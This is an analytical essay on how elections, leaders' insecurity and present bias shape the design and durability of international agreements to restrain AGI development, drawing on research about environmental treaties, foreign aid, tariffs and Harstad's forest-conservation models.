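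### When governments sign treaties

The evidence most comparable to an AI agreement comes from when countries ratify environmental treaties. Cazals and Sauquet, whose 2015 study Harstad reviews, found that rich countries were less likely to ratify these treaties when an election was approaching. Leaders of developing countries often did the reverse, using ratification to improve their chances of staying in office.

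Cazals and Sauquet attribute the difference to what the treaties offer. Developing countries typically get preferential treatment, international support and concessions for taking part, so their leaders can present ratification as a success before an election. Leaders in rich countries have mostly costs to announce. The explanation is plausible, but rich and poor countries also differ in how much their voters know about treaties and in how free their elections are, and either difference could affect when leaders ratify.

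If the explanation is right, an approaching election makes leaders favour agreements that bring benefits before the vote, but doesn't make them hostile to agreements in general. This suggests that a government might be easiest to sign up to an AI restraint agreement shortly before an election if it would receive payments, computing power or access to advanced models, and shortly after one if it would have to give up a lead in AI or pay others to hold back.

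Elections also slow negotiations. Harstad cites Kleine and Minaudier, who found that governments were less likely to conclude international agreements when national elections were coming up. Conconi and Sahuguet suggest that once an agreement is in force, a leader may be especially tempted to break it in an election year, because voters would see the gains before the vote and the retaliation only afterwards.

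Governments can also respond to an approaching election by choosing a painless version of the same policy. A study of 20 democracies between 2009 and 2016, also in Harstad's review, found that "soft" climate policies such as subsidies, research grants and information campaigns increased as elections approached. The AI equivalent might be a grant for safety research or a hotline for reporting incidents, which a leader can announce without asking any company to stop anything.

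### How patient are the people in the room?

Politicians also differ in how patient they are, whatever their chances of staying in office. Few researchers have measured this, because members of Congress rarely take part in experiments.

For *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues recruited 92 American policy elites, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and senior executives, along with 509 university students. Each person made twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty days. The researchers measured patience by how often someone chose to wait. A lottery decided who received money. The elites were more patient than the students on average, but their patience varied a lot.

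This task measures steady impatience but not present bias. Both payments are in the future, so someone with a β of 0.75 would discount both by a quarter, and the bias would cancel out. To detect it, the researchers would have needed to offer some of the money immediately.

The answers are also poor estimates of the discount rate a person would apply to policy. Many students would wait the extra month only for more than $110, which implies an interest rate of more than 200% a year. The task is better for ranking people by patience than for estimating *r*.

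Patience had no noticeable effect on whether people wanted to join a trade agreement. The researchers had expected patient people to be keener because the benefits took time to arrive, and they suggest that their description may not have made the delay clear enough. Patient students did prefer to invite more countries to the negotiations, even though the instructions warned that this would complicate the bargaining. People who were good at anticipating others' moves in a separate game were about 11 percentage points more likely to join, partly because they thought joining would encourage other countries to do the same.

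Patience mattered more once people were warned that their own country might break its word. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) asked 95 American policy elites how likely they were to sign a hypothetical trade agreement, then asked again after telling them all that there was a 50% chance the United States would fail to meet its obligations. The number who put their chance of signing above 60% fell from 61 to 36, and the average chance fell by about 15 percentage points.

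Some theories predict that leaders will sign agreements they may not keep, as long as nobody can punish them. To test this, the researchers randomly told some participants that the agreement had prompt and credible penalties, and others that it had none. The warning deterred people almost equally in both groups, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The fall was about 11 points larger among the most patient participants than among the least patient. The researchers think this is because a broken promise damages a country's reputation over many years, and patient people care more about those years. Nobody can randomly assign patience, though, so some other trait of patient people might explain the difference. The study did control for risk aversion, which had a similar effect of its own.

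The warning also reminded participants that breaking the agreement could reduce their country's credibility, so the answers don't show how many of them would have thought of this unprompted. No group answered twice without hearing the warning, for comparison. The average fall is large enough that some of it is probably real, but a president under pressure from donors and voters might worry about the country's reputation much less than a retired official does in a survey.

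If the result carries over to AI, patient leaders may be less willing than impatient ones to agree to restraint that starts later, because they would worry more about whether the next government would keep the promise. A 50% chance of default is plausible for an agreement whose main sacrifices fall after an election. A negotiator who offered a delayed start might therefore reach agreement fastest with the leaders who cared least whether their country kept it.

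### When distance makes a deal look better

Discounting assumes that if an agreement takes effect in ten years rather than next month, a leader gives it less weight but otherwise sees it the same way. Krebs and Rapport (2012), in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons*, argue that delay also changes what leaders pay attention to. They draw on construal-level theory, according to which people tend to think about distant events in abstract terms, such as whether a goal is worth pursuing. As the events come closer, people think more about whether the plan is practical and what could go wrong.

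Most people have done something like this with an invitation. A talk in another city sounds interesting eight months ahead, but the week before, the speaker is thinking about the early train and the unfinished slides.

When AI restraint is six years away, a leader might think mostly about preventing a catastrophe or being the person who made peace. In the last few months before it starts, the leader would think about which data centres inspectors can enter, which companies will sue and how many people will lose their jobs. The leader could then change their mind even if their β was 1 and the agreement had not changed.

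*Thinking about the distant future promotes the prospects of peace* reports six experiments that support part of this argument. People thought peace was more likely when they considered the distant future than the near future, and the effect was large. This seems to be partly because people think of peace as abstract and far away, so it fits more naturally with a distant date. The experiments measured people's expectations of peace, which may differ from what a leader would give up to get it.

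A distant start date could therefore help negotiators agree on a goal they would have rejected if it took effect immediately. It could also leave them with an agreement that nobody has worked out how to carry out. Negotiators could reduce this risk by settling the inspection rules and the list of covered facilities before signing, so that leaders face the practical difficulties while they can still change the terms.

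### Benefits now, restraint later

Present bias favours a package that delivers its benefits in the current term and starts restraint in the next one. Suppose restraint would cost a government 100 in revenue, and the government would receive cash in return. Harstad's β applies to whatever comes after the next election. Leaving out ordinary discounting, these are the smallest payments the government would accept:

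| Order of events | β = 0.75 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment this term, restraint next term | 75 | 95 |
| Payment and restraint in the same term | 100 | 100 |
| Restraint this term, payment next term | 133 | 105 |

When β is 0.75, reversing the order raises the price by more than three quarters. When β is 0.95, it hardly matters.

The government that pays may be present-biased too, and would rather pay after its next election. If both governments have the same β, delaying the payment gains them nothing, because the delay makes the payment feel cheaper to one and less valuable to the other by the same proportion. But suppose an elected government with a β of 0.75 is paying a secure autocrat with a β of 0.95. The autocrat would accept 105 next term instead of 100 now, and promising 105 next term feels to the elected government like paying 79 today, so both might prefer the delay.

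The autocrat may have reason to doubt the promise. Harstad describes the same problem with payments for conserving forests. If a promise of money next year is enough to stop logging this year, the donor is tempted to repeat the promise next year instead of paying. Once the forest's owner expects this, the promise stops working and logging resumes.

Delaying restraint also gives AI developers time to rush. According to Mongabay's *Do elections spur deforestation* (2023), Joeri Morpurgo and colleagues found that competitive elections may drive deforestation, and suggested that some landowners might be clearing trees early for fear of stricter laws after the vote. AI companies would have the same incentive. If a cap on training took effect in three years, they could first train the largest models they could afford, and the cap might arrive after the systems it was meant to prevent. If automated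 AI researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a cap that began after the 2028 presidential election would be too late.

Even without a rush, successive governments have to keep choosing restraint. Harstad points out that conservationists must win in every period to keep a forest standing, because loggers need to win only once to clear it. The government can collect the loggers' offer immediately, but the conservationists' payments arrive over many years, and a low β reduces the weight it gives to all the later ones. Superintelligence seems similar, because one government that gave in could undo decades of its predecessors' restraint. Each new government would also decide after its predecessor had spent whatever the country received for signing. Harstad argues that a treaty can make use of present bias by binding future governments, but this works only if breaking the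 treaty would harm them enough.

Plan A's schedule would appeal to a present-biased leader, because the boom comes first and the full pause begins only in 2035. Signing in 2029 would also put a new American president as far as possible from the next presidential election. But a president who signed that year and won re-election would still be in office when the pause began, and would have to halt AI progress at the height of the boom. Scher and colleagues propose a training cap that would require much of the sacrifice soon after signing, so a later government would have less of it left to cancel.

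## Why do insecure leaders prefer payment up front?

A leader who expects to lose office soon will often accept a small payment today instead of a much larger one spread over many years. Paying up front can therefore save the other side a lot of money, but that side can't withhold the money if the leader later breaks the agreement.

### How much early payment saves

Suppose a state offers 10 a year for ten years in return for AI restraint, and discounts its own future spending at 3%. At a discount rate *r*, the value today of that steady stream is

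value = 10 × (1 − e^(−10*r*)) / *r*

The promise costs the payer about 86 in today's money. With no legacy weight, the secure leader from the earlier examples, who discounts at 8%, values it at about 69, and the insecure leader, who discounts at 23%, values it at about 39.

The insecure leader would therefore accept 40 now instead of the stream, and the payer would save 46. The secure leader would accept no less than 69, so the payer could save at most 17. With a legacy weight of one half, the insecure leader would want about 63, and the saving would shrink to about 24.

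Doubts about the payer make future payments worth less to a leader, just as insecurity does. If both leaders thought the payer had a 10% chance of stopping each year, the secure leader would value the stream at 46 and the insecure one at 29. Even a leader who doesn't fear losing office might then ask for the money up front. Elected leaders have another reason to ask for it up front, because voters may blame them for announcing a payment that never arrives.

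A ruler who fears exile or prison may want cash for reasons besides a high discount rate. Cash can pay the palace guard this month, and the ruler can take some of it abroad.

### What the payer gives up

Suppose restraint costs the insecure leader 3 a year in lost growth and tax revenue for as long as they are in office. All three of these schedules are worth about 39 to that leader, before subtracting the cost of restraint:

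| Payment schedule | Cost to the payer | Leader's loss from breaking the deal just after the first payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a year for ten years | 86 | 27 |
| 23 now, then 4 a year for ten years | 58 | 4 |
| 39 now | 39 | −12 (a gain) |

If the payer hands over everything at the start, the leader gains by breaking the agreement the next day. If the payer spreads the money evenly, the leader would lose 7 for every year in office after breaking it, but the agreement costs more than twice as much. The middle schedule saves the payer 28 compared with equal instalments and still gives the leader a reason to comply, but a weak one that a secret AI project worth more than 4 to the leader would outweigh.

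Leverage over an insecure leader is expensive. To make that leader lose 10 more by cheating, the payer has to move enough money into later years to raise its own costs by about 12. With the secure leader, the same increase would raise the payer's costs by less than 3.

Economists who study agreements that no court can enforce usually favour late payment. A payment due in year ten gives the recipient a reason to comply until then, which a payment on the first day does not. Ray (2002) proves a general version of this in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*. If the payer can commit to the current deal but the recipient can break it, every efficient series of deals eventually reaches a phase in which the recipient gets the best terms it could.

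An impatient recipient wants the good terms first. *Impatience vs. incentives* (Zhu and Opp, 2014) shows that when the recipient's impatience conflicts strongly with incentives, the best contract alternates between favouring the recipient and favouring the payer. Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral (2020) also find cycles in a model where the recipient is less patient and knows things the payer doesn't. An AI agreement built this way might have a large payment at signing, several years of small payments, and another large payment when the leader renewed it.

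The table is based on the assumption that the leader loses the same amount from restraint every year. If AGI got closer during the agreement, the temptation to break it would grow, and the payer would have to increase the instalments over time. An insecure leader would give those larger, later instalments very little weight when deciding whether to sign.

Instalments also work only if the payer is willing to stop them. The World Bank found in 1992 that borrowing governments had met about half of its loan conditions, but that the Bank had released nearly all of the money. Pakistan received 22 adjustment loans between 1970 and 1997, all on condition that it cut its budget deficit, but the deficit stayed at 7% of GDP.

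Some scholars think donors enforce conditions only on countries they don't need. Girod and Tobin (2016), in *Take the Money and Run*, object that many strategically important countries comply and many unimportant ones don't. Still, a state whose restraint was worth buying would be important almost by definition, so the payer might well overlook a blocked inspection if withholding an instalment could end the agreement.

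#### When an advance helps

An unconditional first payment can make people more likely to keep a promise. Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues offered Indian farmers money to clear their fields without burning crop residue, as they report in *Money (Not) to Burn* (2026). Some farmers, chosen at random, received part of the money in advance, whether or not they later complied. They were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to comply than farmers offered the standard contract, even though they had less left to earn by complying. The trial involved about 1,700 farmers in 171 villages, according to J-PAL's *The impact of payments for ecosystem services on crop burning in India*.

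The researchers expected this because some farmers lacked the cash to clear their fields another way, and some doubted that they would ever be paid. A government might need an advance for similar reasons, for example to compensate AI companies before ordering them to stop. But the comparison is limited, because a government might expect to gain far more from building AGI in secret than the little a farmer gains from burning a field.

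### Aid and tariffs

Lowering tariffs does harm right away and brings benefits later, as AI restraint might. Firms that compete with imports soon lose profits and cut jobs, while the economy takes years to adjust. Kono and Montinola, political scientists at the University of California, Davis, argue that secure autocrats will open their markets without help because they expect to be in power when the benefits arrive. Insecure autocrats, they argue, need money first to buy off or repress the people who lose.

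Kono and Montinola tested this on 66 autocracies between 1982 and 2002. They compared average tariffs with the aid each country received and with its leader's predicted chance of staying in power that year. Aid was associated with significantly lower tariffs only when that chance was below about 92%, as it was in roughly a tenth of the sample.

For the least secure leaders, who had about an 80% chance of staying in office through the year, a one-standard-deviation increase in aid went with a tariff cut of 30 percentage points. The cut was 11 points at the fifth percentile of security and 7 at the tenth. The insecure leader in the examples above has an 82% chance of lasting a year, so most of the autocrats in this study were much safer. The 30-point figure deserves the least weight because it comes from the extreme edge of the data. Donors may also have favoured rulers who already planned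 to lower tariffs.

In Kono and Montinola's account, aid made these leaders safe enough to cut tariffs, which they would have done anyway if they had felt secure. The aid wasn't a payment for the cuts, since they say recipients typically ignore conditions on aid once they have the money.

If this carries over to AI, an early payment would encourage restraint only where a secure leader would favour it. In the earlier example with AGI five years away, a payment that made the insecure leader as safe as the secure one would lower the insecure leader's reservation price from 4 to −3 if restraint avoided an expected loss of 120. If restraint avoided an expected loss of only 60, the same payment would raise the reservation price from 23 to 37.

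The payer might also dislike how the money is used. The rulers whose tariffs responded to aid are the kind that Wright found tend to use it badly. In *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (2013), Kono and Montinola find that autocracies are more likely than democracies to divert development aid to their armed forces. They describe how Uganda cut its own health spending by 57 cents for each extra dollar of health aid while its military spending rose. A government paid for a public AI project could similarly move its own funds into a secret military one.

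### Agreements that keep a leader in office

The other side can reward a leader without sending money if the agreement itself makes the leader safer. Investment treaties seem to do this for autocrats. These treaties let a foreign company take a government to an international tribunal if the government seizes the company's property.

Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff argue in *Cooperative Autocracies* that these treaties change little in most democracies, where investors already trust the courts. In an autocracy, a treaty can persuade foreigners to invest, and the ruler can then steer contracts and partnerships towards supporters. Qatar's Al Thani signed 49 such treaties and Belarus's Lukashenko signed 50, while Israel's Rabin signed 10.

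Arias and colleagues followed as many as 1,179 leaders in 143 developing countries between 1960 and 2013. They estimate that a leader's first treaty lowered the hazard of losing office by 87% in the most autocratic states, but they found no clear effect in countries scoring 5 or more on a democracy scale from −10 to 10.

An 87% reduction is hard to believe, and the coefficients in their main table seem to imply a smaller one. Their models use the natural logarithm of one plus the number of treaties, which rises by 0.69 with the first treaty. By my calculation, that gives a reduction of roughly 40–45% in the most autocratic states.

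Even a 40% reduction in the risk of losing office would be valuable to an insecure leader. If holding office is worth 10 a year, cutting the annual risk from 20% to 12% raises the value of holding office by about 23, which is more than half of the 40 in cash that the leader would have accepted in place of the ten-year stream.

Rulers with good prospects might simply find it easier to get treaties. Arias and colleagues report similar results after matching leaders on observable characteristics and after leaving out those who served less than two years. They also used an instrumental variable, a method that looks for differences in treaty signing unrelated to a leader's prospects. Bond markets provide some separate evidence. Autocracies' bonds did better than expected in the days after a signing, while democracies' bonds did not.

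A reward of this kind largely avoids the choice between speed and leverage. Investors can respond within days, and a ruler who later abandons the treaty could lose their confidence. An AI agreement would work the same way only if investors or the ruler's supporters welcomed it, and a strict cap on training might deter investors. Negotiators could combine the cap with legal protection for foreign-owned data centres that run permitted models, but it is unclear whether this would make a ruler any safer.

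### When does money help a leader survive?

Money could also lengthen a leader's time in office, which would make the leader more willing to wait for the rest of the package. Researchers disagree about whether aid keeps leaders in office longer and, if it does, under what conditions.

*Coming into Money* (Licht 2010) analysed 4,692 yearly records of leaders from 1960 to 2001. Aid helped democratic leaders most just after they took office, when their supporters were most united, but hurt them as dissatisfaction grew. It helped autocrats more over time, as their coalitions became firmer. Outside money could destabilise an autocrat without a firm coalition, perhaps because it gave rivals more to fight over. If Licht is right, a general who has just seized power has the strongest reason to ask for cash immediately, but might also be in the most danger after receiving it.

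Kono and Montinola (2009), in *Does Foreign Aid Support Autocrats, Democrats, or Both?*, also find that autocrats benefit more from aid that continues for years. They argue that autocrats can save it for a crisis, while current aid does more for democratic governments. The National Interest's *The Political Roots of Poverty* instead claims that aid matters most to autocrats early on, when they still have to buy support. It estimates that each dollar of aid per person improves an autocrat's chance of surviving another year by about 4%.

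*Aid is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2016) casts doubt on one of the studies behind the idea that aid protects leaders. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith reported in 2010 that leaders were safer when they had money from sources such as oil and aid. Bermeo points out that their result was statistically significant for oil but far from significant for aid, with a p-value of 0.87. Aid may still help some leaders at some moments, as Licht argues, but a negotiator shouldn't count on a payment to make its recipient more secure.

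In a democracy, the leader also needs voters to credit them for the money, and Jablonski (2024) explains in *Voting for Foreign Aid* why voters may not. A school with a donor's name on it might make voters doubt that their own government can build schools, and people in the next town might resent being left out. Jablonski also cites an experiment in which Ugandan members of parliament supported a development project more strongly when they believed their own government had funded it. An elected leader might therefore prefer a tariff cut won in tough negotiations to a larger grant that looks like charity.

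Licht's result and the finding that leaders of developing countries tend to ratify environmental treaties as elections approach can both hold. The treaty study measured when leaders chose to ratify, while Licht measured whether aid kept them in power. A leader could be keen to sign before an election even if money arriving then did little for their chances of staying in office. A payer who wants an elected government to last would probably do better to deliver the money in the months after an election.

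### Coalition size and the price of a concession

A leader's expected time in office affects when they want the money, but the amount also depends on how many supporters they must satisfy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, model aid as a payment for policy concessions, such as a vote at the United Nations. The key variable in their model is the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

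Suppose a concession makes every supporter worse off by $10. A ruler who depends on 1,000 officers and officials can compensate them with $10,000 in private payments. An elected leader who depends on ten million voters would need $100 million, and would have to spend much of it on things like roads and clinics, which also benefit opponents.

In this model, both leaders gain from the deal but the recipient's citizens lose, because they live with the concession and few of them receive any of the money. An earlier version, *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007), assumes that leaders want to stay in office as long as possible, which leaves little room for the legacy weight.

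Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared these predictions with aid from rich democracies between 1960 and 2001. Poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, those with larger coalitions, more wealth or a more important concession to offer received more aid.

Leaders with coalitions of different sizes can therefore be equally insecure. A new military ruler with shaky support and a prime minister whose government could fall next month would both want payment at once, but the military ruler might not need much, while the prime minister would need far more.

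The theory assumes that a concession hurts supporters roughly equally, which may be wrong for AI. The biggest losers from restraint could be generals who wanted new weapons, or AI company owners who are close to the ruler. If those people make up much of a small coalition, the ruler could be very expensive to satisfy.

Bermeo's main objection is that aid isn't always cash. A donor can pay for something the government would never have bought, such as a vaccination programme, which frees up no money for the ruler to spend elsewhere. Leaders usually prefer money they control, so a donor who insists on vaccinations has to give more to buy the same favour. In Bermeo's illustration, two units of flexible aid buy as much cooperation as three units of restricted aid.

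Bermeo tested this indirectly with data on 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010. During the Cold War, countries that received more aid were less likely to become more democratic. Afterwards, this was true only of the most strategically important recipients, which Bermeo defined as the top five recipients of US military aid. The pattern suggests that donors give flexible money when they badly need a favour. A state with a serious AI programme would be in a strong position to demand such money.

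The theory's evidence also comes from aid to poorer countries. China, France and the United Arab Emirates don't depend on foreign aid, and a sum that would transform the budget of a small dictatorship would hardly matter to them. Coalition size might still affect what their leaders want, but we can't tell from the aid data how much.

### How soon each AI benefit would count

No known study compares how quickly leaders would gain from the benefits they might receive for AI restraint. The ranking below, from fastest to slowest, is inferred from how long each benefit would take to deliver and from the evidence about aid and treaties.

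| Benefit | When a leader could claim credit | Could the payer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Within days of approval | No, once paid |
| Tariff relief | Weeks or months | Yes, at some cost to its own importers |
| Chips and computing access | Weeks if rented, months if shipped | Yes if rented, hardly if shipped |
| Security guarantees | At signing, but mostly once forces and plans are in place | Yes, at a cost to its reputation with allies |
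| Data centres | One to three years | Partly, by withholding new chips and support |
| Shares in future AI profits | Perhaps many years | Yes, unless the leader has received tradable shares |

Cash benefits the recipient fastest, but the payer may be slow to approve it. Members of the US Congress, for example, might dislike paying a foreign government mainly for stopping something. Critics could also accuse the recipient government of selling the country's future, which would reduce the credit its leader could claim.

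Tariff relief and rented computing power look like the best compromise for an insecure leader. Both are instalments that start quickly and that the payer could stop later. Exporters could see new orders within months of a tariff cut, and companies could start using computers abroad almost as soon as they had an account. An insecure leader would still put little value on the later years.

The value of a security guarantee depends on what the leader fears. From the day it is signed, a guarantee against foreign attack could help a ruler worried about invasion, especially if the announcement made an enemy hesitate. It would do little for a ruler who feared a coup. Protection against a coup could be worth more than any other benefit, but a democratic payer might be unwilling to promise that to a dictator.

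A data centre takes so long to build that the leader who negotiated it might leave office before it opens. A groundbreaking ceremony would give the leader some of the credit earlier. A data centre that opens in two years would have to be worth 63 on opening day to match 40 in cash today for the insecure leader, and 47 for the secure one. A single payout of AI profits in ten years would have to be about 400 for the insecure leader and 89 for the secure one.

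An insecure leader could avoid the delay by selling the right to future profits. Investors who discounted at 10% would pay about 63 today for a reliable 10 a year over ten years, well above the 39 that this leader thinks it is worth. The payer could still make the payments conditional on restraint, although investors would then pay less because the country might break the agreement. But after the sale, stopping the payments would hurt the investors, while the leader would already have the cash.

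## What happens to the bargain when the leader changes?

An agreement on AI restraint that suited the leader who signed it can look bad to the successor who inherits it. The signer may already have spent the payment, the successor may be more or less secure in office than the signer was, and AGI will be closer than it was at the signing.

A change of leader can threaten an agreement or strengthen it. In the earlier example, AGI is five years away, the gains are 100, the avoided loss is 60 and current benefits are 10. The insecure leader, who has a 20% yearly hazard of losing office, would accept restraint for 23. Suppose a secure leader (5%) takes over three years later, when AGI is two years away. The new leader would want 44 to continue, and even a successor as insecure as the signer would want 35. But if the avoided loss were 120, the secure successor would keep the agreement without compensation,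 and would give up something worth 7 to save it.

Leaders know that someone will replace them, and what they expect from that person affects what they do now.

### How fear of the next government weakens restraint

*The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2022) models a forest that passes from one government to the next. In each period, the party in power decides what fraction of the remaining forest to clear. Standing forest benefits everyone a little in every period. Clearing it brings in money, which is again worth an extra Δ to the party in power. As before, *p* is a party's chance of holding power in any later period.

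An all-or-nothing version, with AGI in place of the forest, shows why the successor matters. Suppose a party values restraint at 12 for each four-year term and multiplies the value of anything one term later by 0.85. Permanent restraint is worth 12 / (1 − 0.85) = 80. Building AGI is worth 60 to the party if it is in power when AGI is built and 20 if its rivals are. The party has an even chance of being in power in any later term.

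If the party expects every later government to hold back, it compares 80 with 60 and holds back too. If it expects the next government to build AGI, waiting is worth one term of restraint plus an even chance of 60 or 20 next term:

12 + 0.85 × 40 = 46

This is less than 60, so the party builds AGI now, although it would have preferred that nobody ever did.

With these numbers, the party builds AGI if it thinks each later government has more than about an 18% chance of building it. The party would be much more willing to wait if it didn't mind who was in power when AGI arrived. If AGI were worth 60 to the party either way, waiting would be worth at least 63, even if the next government were sure to build it.

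### How small changes multiply

In Harstad's own model, governments clear part of the forest each period, and clearing costs more the faster they do it. If a party expects later governments to clear one percentage point more per period, it clears more itself, by

feedback = δ(1 − *p*)Δ / (*c*[1 − δ(1 − *x*)])

percentage points. Here δ is the discount factor, *c* measures how steeply the cost of clearing rises, and *x* is the fraction that later governments clear. The feedback is zero if the party is sure to stay in power or doesn't care who clears the forest.

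Using rough figures for Brazil, Harstad calculates a feedback of 0.69. Suppose a new fine would lead today's government to clear 1 unit less if it expected later governments to carry on as before. If it expects the fine to make later governments clear 1 unit less too, it cuts its own clearing by a further 0.69. The next governments reason the same way, which adds another 0.48, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.69), or about 3.2 units, of which the extra 2.2 is the conservation multiplier.

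Harstad presents these figures as a very first attempt. He chose a value of *p*, one in seven, to reproduce the observed loss of about 2% of the forest every four years. With the same numbers, a party sure of staying in power would clear only 0.5%.

If AI restraint works similarly, a small sign that the next government will keep an agreement could matter a lot. Public support from the opposition before the signing might do more than a larger payment, because it would give the current government and each later one the same reason to hold back.

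Harstad also considers parties that disagree about how much forest to clear. Suppose a green party would ideally clear none and a brown party would ideally clear 30% each term, and they are equally likely to hold power. In office, the green party clears 8% and the brown party 33%. Each expects the other to manage the remaining forest badly, so each sees less point in leaving it alone. Even the brown party reasons this way, though it thinks its rival will clear too little.

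Paying only the green party can backfire. The green party clears less, but the brown party then clears more, because it gets even less use out of forest it leaves to its rival. Paying the brown party leads both parties to clear less. For AI, this suggests that a state buying restraint should make an offer that appeals to the party that most wants to race, even if that party is in opposition during the talks.

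### Paying every term or paying once

Conservationists are already at a disadvantage because they have to win every time, while loggers have to win only once. Turnover adds to this disadvantage because a party in power doesn't expect to collect all of a donor's later payments.

Suppose a donor promises 15 a term for as long as restraint lasts. At a discount factor of 0.85, the promise costs the donor 100 in today's money. The party in power gets the first 15 for certain, but gets later payments only when it holds office:

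| Party's chance of holding power in a later term | Value of the promise to that party |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 58 |
| 1 in 7 | 27 |
| None | 15 |

A company that wanted the government to build AGI could offset the donor's promise by offering a single payment of the amount in the right-hand column. When the party has a one-in-seven chance of holding power later, the donor needs about 3.7 times as much money as the company to have the same influence. Harstad derives the same ratios from the full model.

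The outcome here is inefficient even if everyone with a stake can pay, unlike in most models of lobbying, and higher stakes can make it worse. Harstad finds that if the donor's stake and the lobby's grow in proportion, governments may clear more forest even when the donor's stake is larger. With *p* at one half and little clearing, this happens as long as the donor's stake is less than about 1.7 times the lobby's. More powerful AI would probably raise both the profits from building it and the danger, so governments would not necessarily hold back more as the danger grew.

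AI companies can have this kind of influence without handing over cash, because a government that let them build AGI could get investment, campaign donations and a share of the tax revenue within its term.

### Paying the party, the public or the company

The donor could instead pay for something that benefits everyone, such as hospitals. The party in power would value each dollar less than cash it controlled, but would still benefit from the hospitals after losing an election. Let γ be the value to the party of a dollar spent this way, compared with a dollar of cash. If governments clear little of the forest, Harstad's condition for preferring public spending is roughly

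γ > 1 − δ(1 − *p*)

With δ at 0.85, a party with an even chance of holding power later has to value the public spending at more than 58 cents on the dollar. For a party with a one-in-seven chance, 27 cents is enough.

The donor could also pay the lobby to stop lobbying. This works better than paying the ruling party if the lobby is more likely to be the relevant one in later periods than the party is to be in power. For it to work better than public spending too, the lobby needs a high chance of being the relevant one in any later period, at least about 65% if γ is 0.7.

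A large AI company could easily pass that test. Google will probably still be lobbying Washington in 2037, whoever is president, so it has a reason to care about payments that arrive then. Instead of cash, donors could give it long contracts to run permitted models. But paying companies not to build AGI might encourage others to start AGI projects in the hope of being paid to stop, and voters might object to rewarding the firms that created the danger.

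An insecure leader wants flexible cash at signing, but the agreement is more likely to last if the money goes to public spending that the next government's voters would miss. In any single term, cash for the ruling party buys more restraint than public spending does, so even a donor who promised to fund hospitals would be inclined to switch to cash later. Disputes can also arise over who controls money for public spending, as they did with Norway's payments to Brazil.

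### Is building AGI like clearing a forest?

Deforestation and building AGI are both hard to undo. A government could shut down an AGI system, but copies might survive elsewhere, and the people who built it would still know how to build it. Harstad's algebra also carries over if we replace the remaining forest with the chance that nobody has built AGI yet. Each government then chooses how hard to pursue AGI, and so how much to reduce that chance during its term.

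The political stakes could be much higher with AGI than with forests, because clearing a forest gives the ruling party money for a few years, while AGI might help it stay in power for good. In the all-or-nothing example, suppose the party so feared its rivals using AGI this way that it valued AGI under them at −40 instead of 20. It would then build AGI itself if it thought each later government had more than a 7% chance of doing so, compared with a threshold of 18% before.

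A president has to consider the chance that anyone, at home or abroad, will build AGI, because the United States can't preserve a world without AGI if China builds it. Brazil, by contrast, can keep its forest standing whatever Indonesia does. AGI also gets cheaper to build as chips and algorithms improve, so each successor faces a stronger temptation than the last, whereas in Harstad's main model the temptation stays the same.

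Waiting to build AGI has a benefit that waiting to cut down a forest lacks, because safety research could make AGI less dangerous to build later. Plan A relies on this, since its pause ends with superintelligence in 2040. A leader who supports that plan wants a successor to build superintelligence eventually, and fears only that one will build it too soon. This makes restraint somewhat easier to sustain than permanent conservation, though a successor tempted to build early can always say that the research has gone far enough.

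### Signing a treaty to bind the next government

Leaders who fear what their successors will do may sign a treaty partly to limit them. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, study how this motive affects the number of countries that join.

In the model, identical countries decide whether to join a treaty on pollution. The members choose the level of effort that is best for them as a group. When another country joins, the existing members do more, because they start to count the harm their pollution does there. The newcomer benefits from this but also has to do more itself, and the cost of effort rises steeply. Countries without present bias therefore stop joining once the treaty has three members.

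Present bias gives a government another reason to join, because a treaty that starts later can hold its successors to an effort that it isn't willing to make today. The number of members, *m*, can then be as large as

*m* ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²) / (ε/γ)²)

In this formula, β is the present bias from earlier (1 means none). The symbol γ now stands for the harm that a country's pollution does at home, and ε for the harm it does in each other country. Rounding down gives these limits:

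| Harm in each other country, relative to harm at home (ε/γ) | β = 0.95 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully global) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

When most of the harm falls at home, a biased government joins mainly to control its own successors and has to do little extra for the other members. If the harm is fully global, however, the treaty requires far more effort than the government wants even from its successors. The limit is then three for any β, because the formula never gives more than 3.4.

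Superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people everywhere, so the top row seems right for that risk. In that case, domestic politics would not enlarge a treaty that required the full effort from its members. A small membership might be enough at first, since the US and China have most of the leading developers. The model leaves out side payments and sanctions against non-members, both of which could bring in more members.

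Other dangers from AI fall mostly on the country that builds it. A future government could use AI to spy on its opponents, or generals could use it to seize power. A ruling party that expects to lose an election has good reason to fear this, and might welcome a treaty that stopped its rivals from building such systems. An AI agreement that also covered these dangers could therefore attract more countries, although few governments would let foreign inspectors look for evidence of domestic spying.

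#### A modest treaty that anyone can join

Many treaties require a fixed contribution from each member, however many countries join. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands, under which each member must protect at least one site, grew from 23 countries in 1975 to 172. Under the usual theory, no country would join such a treaty, because a new member doesn't lead the others to do more.

Harstad and Kessler show that present-biased governments would join anyway, as long as the treaty requires them to do no more than a fraction 2(1 − β)/β beyond what they would do alone. With β at 0.75, every country would accept a requirement to do up to 67% more. With β at 0.95, the limit is about 11%, and without bias (β = 1) it is zero.

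This limit doesn't depend on how much of the harm is global, so it could apply to AI even if superintelligence threatens everyone equally. But when a danger is global, each country acting alone does much less than would be best for all of them, so doing two-thirds more would still not amount to much. A treaty of this kind might get many countries to register their data centres or report accidents, but it seems unlikely to get them to give up AGI.

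#### Would they keep it?

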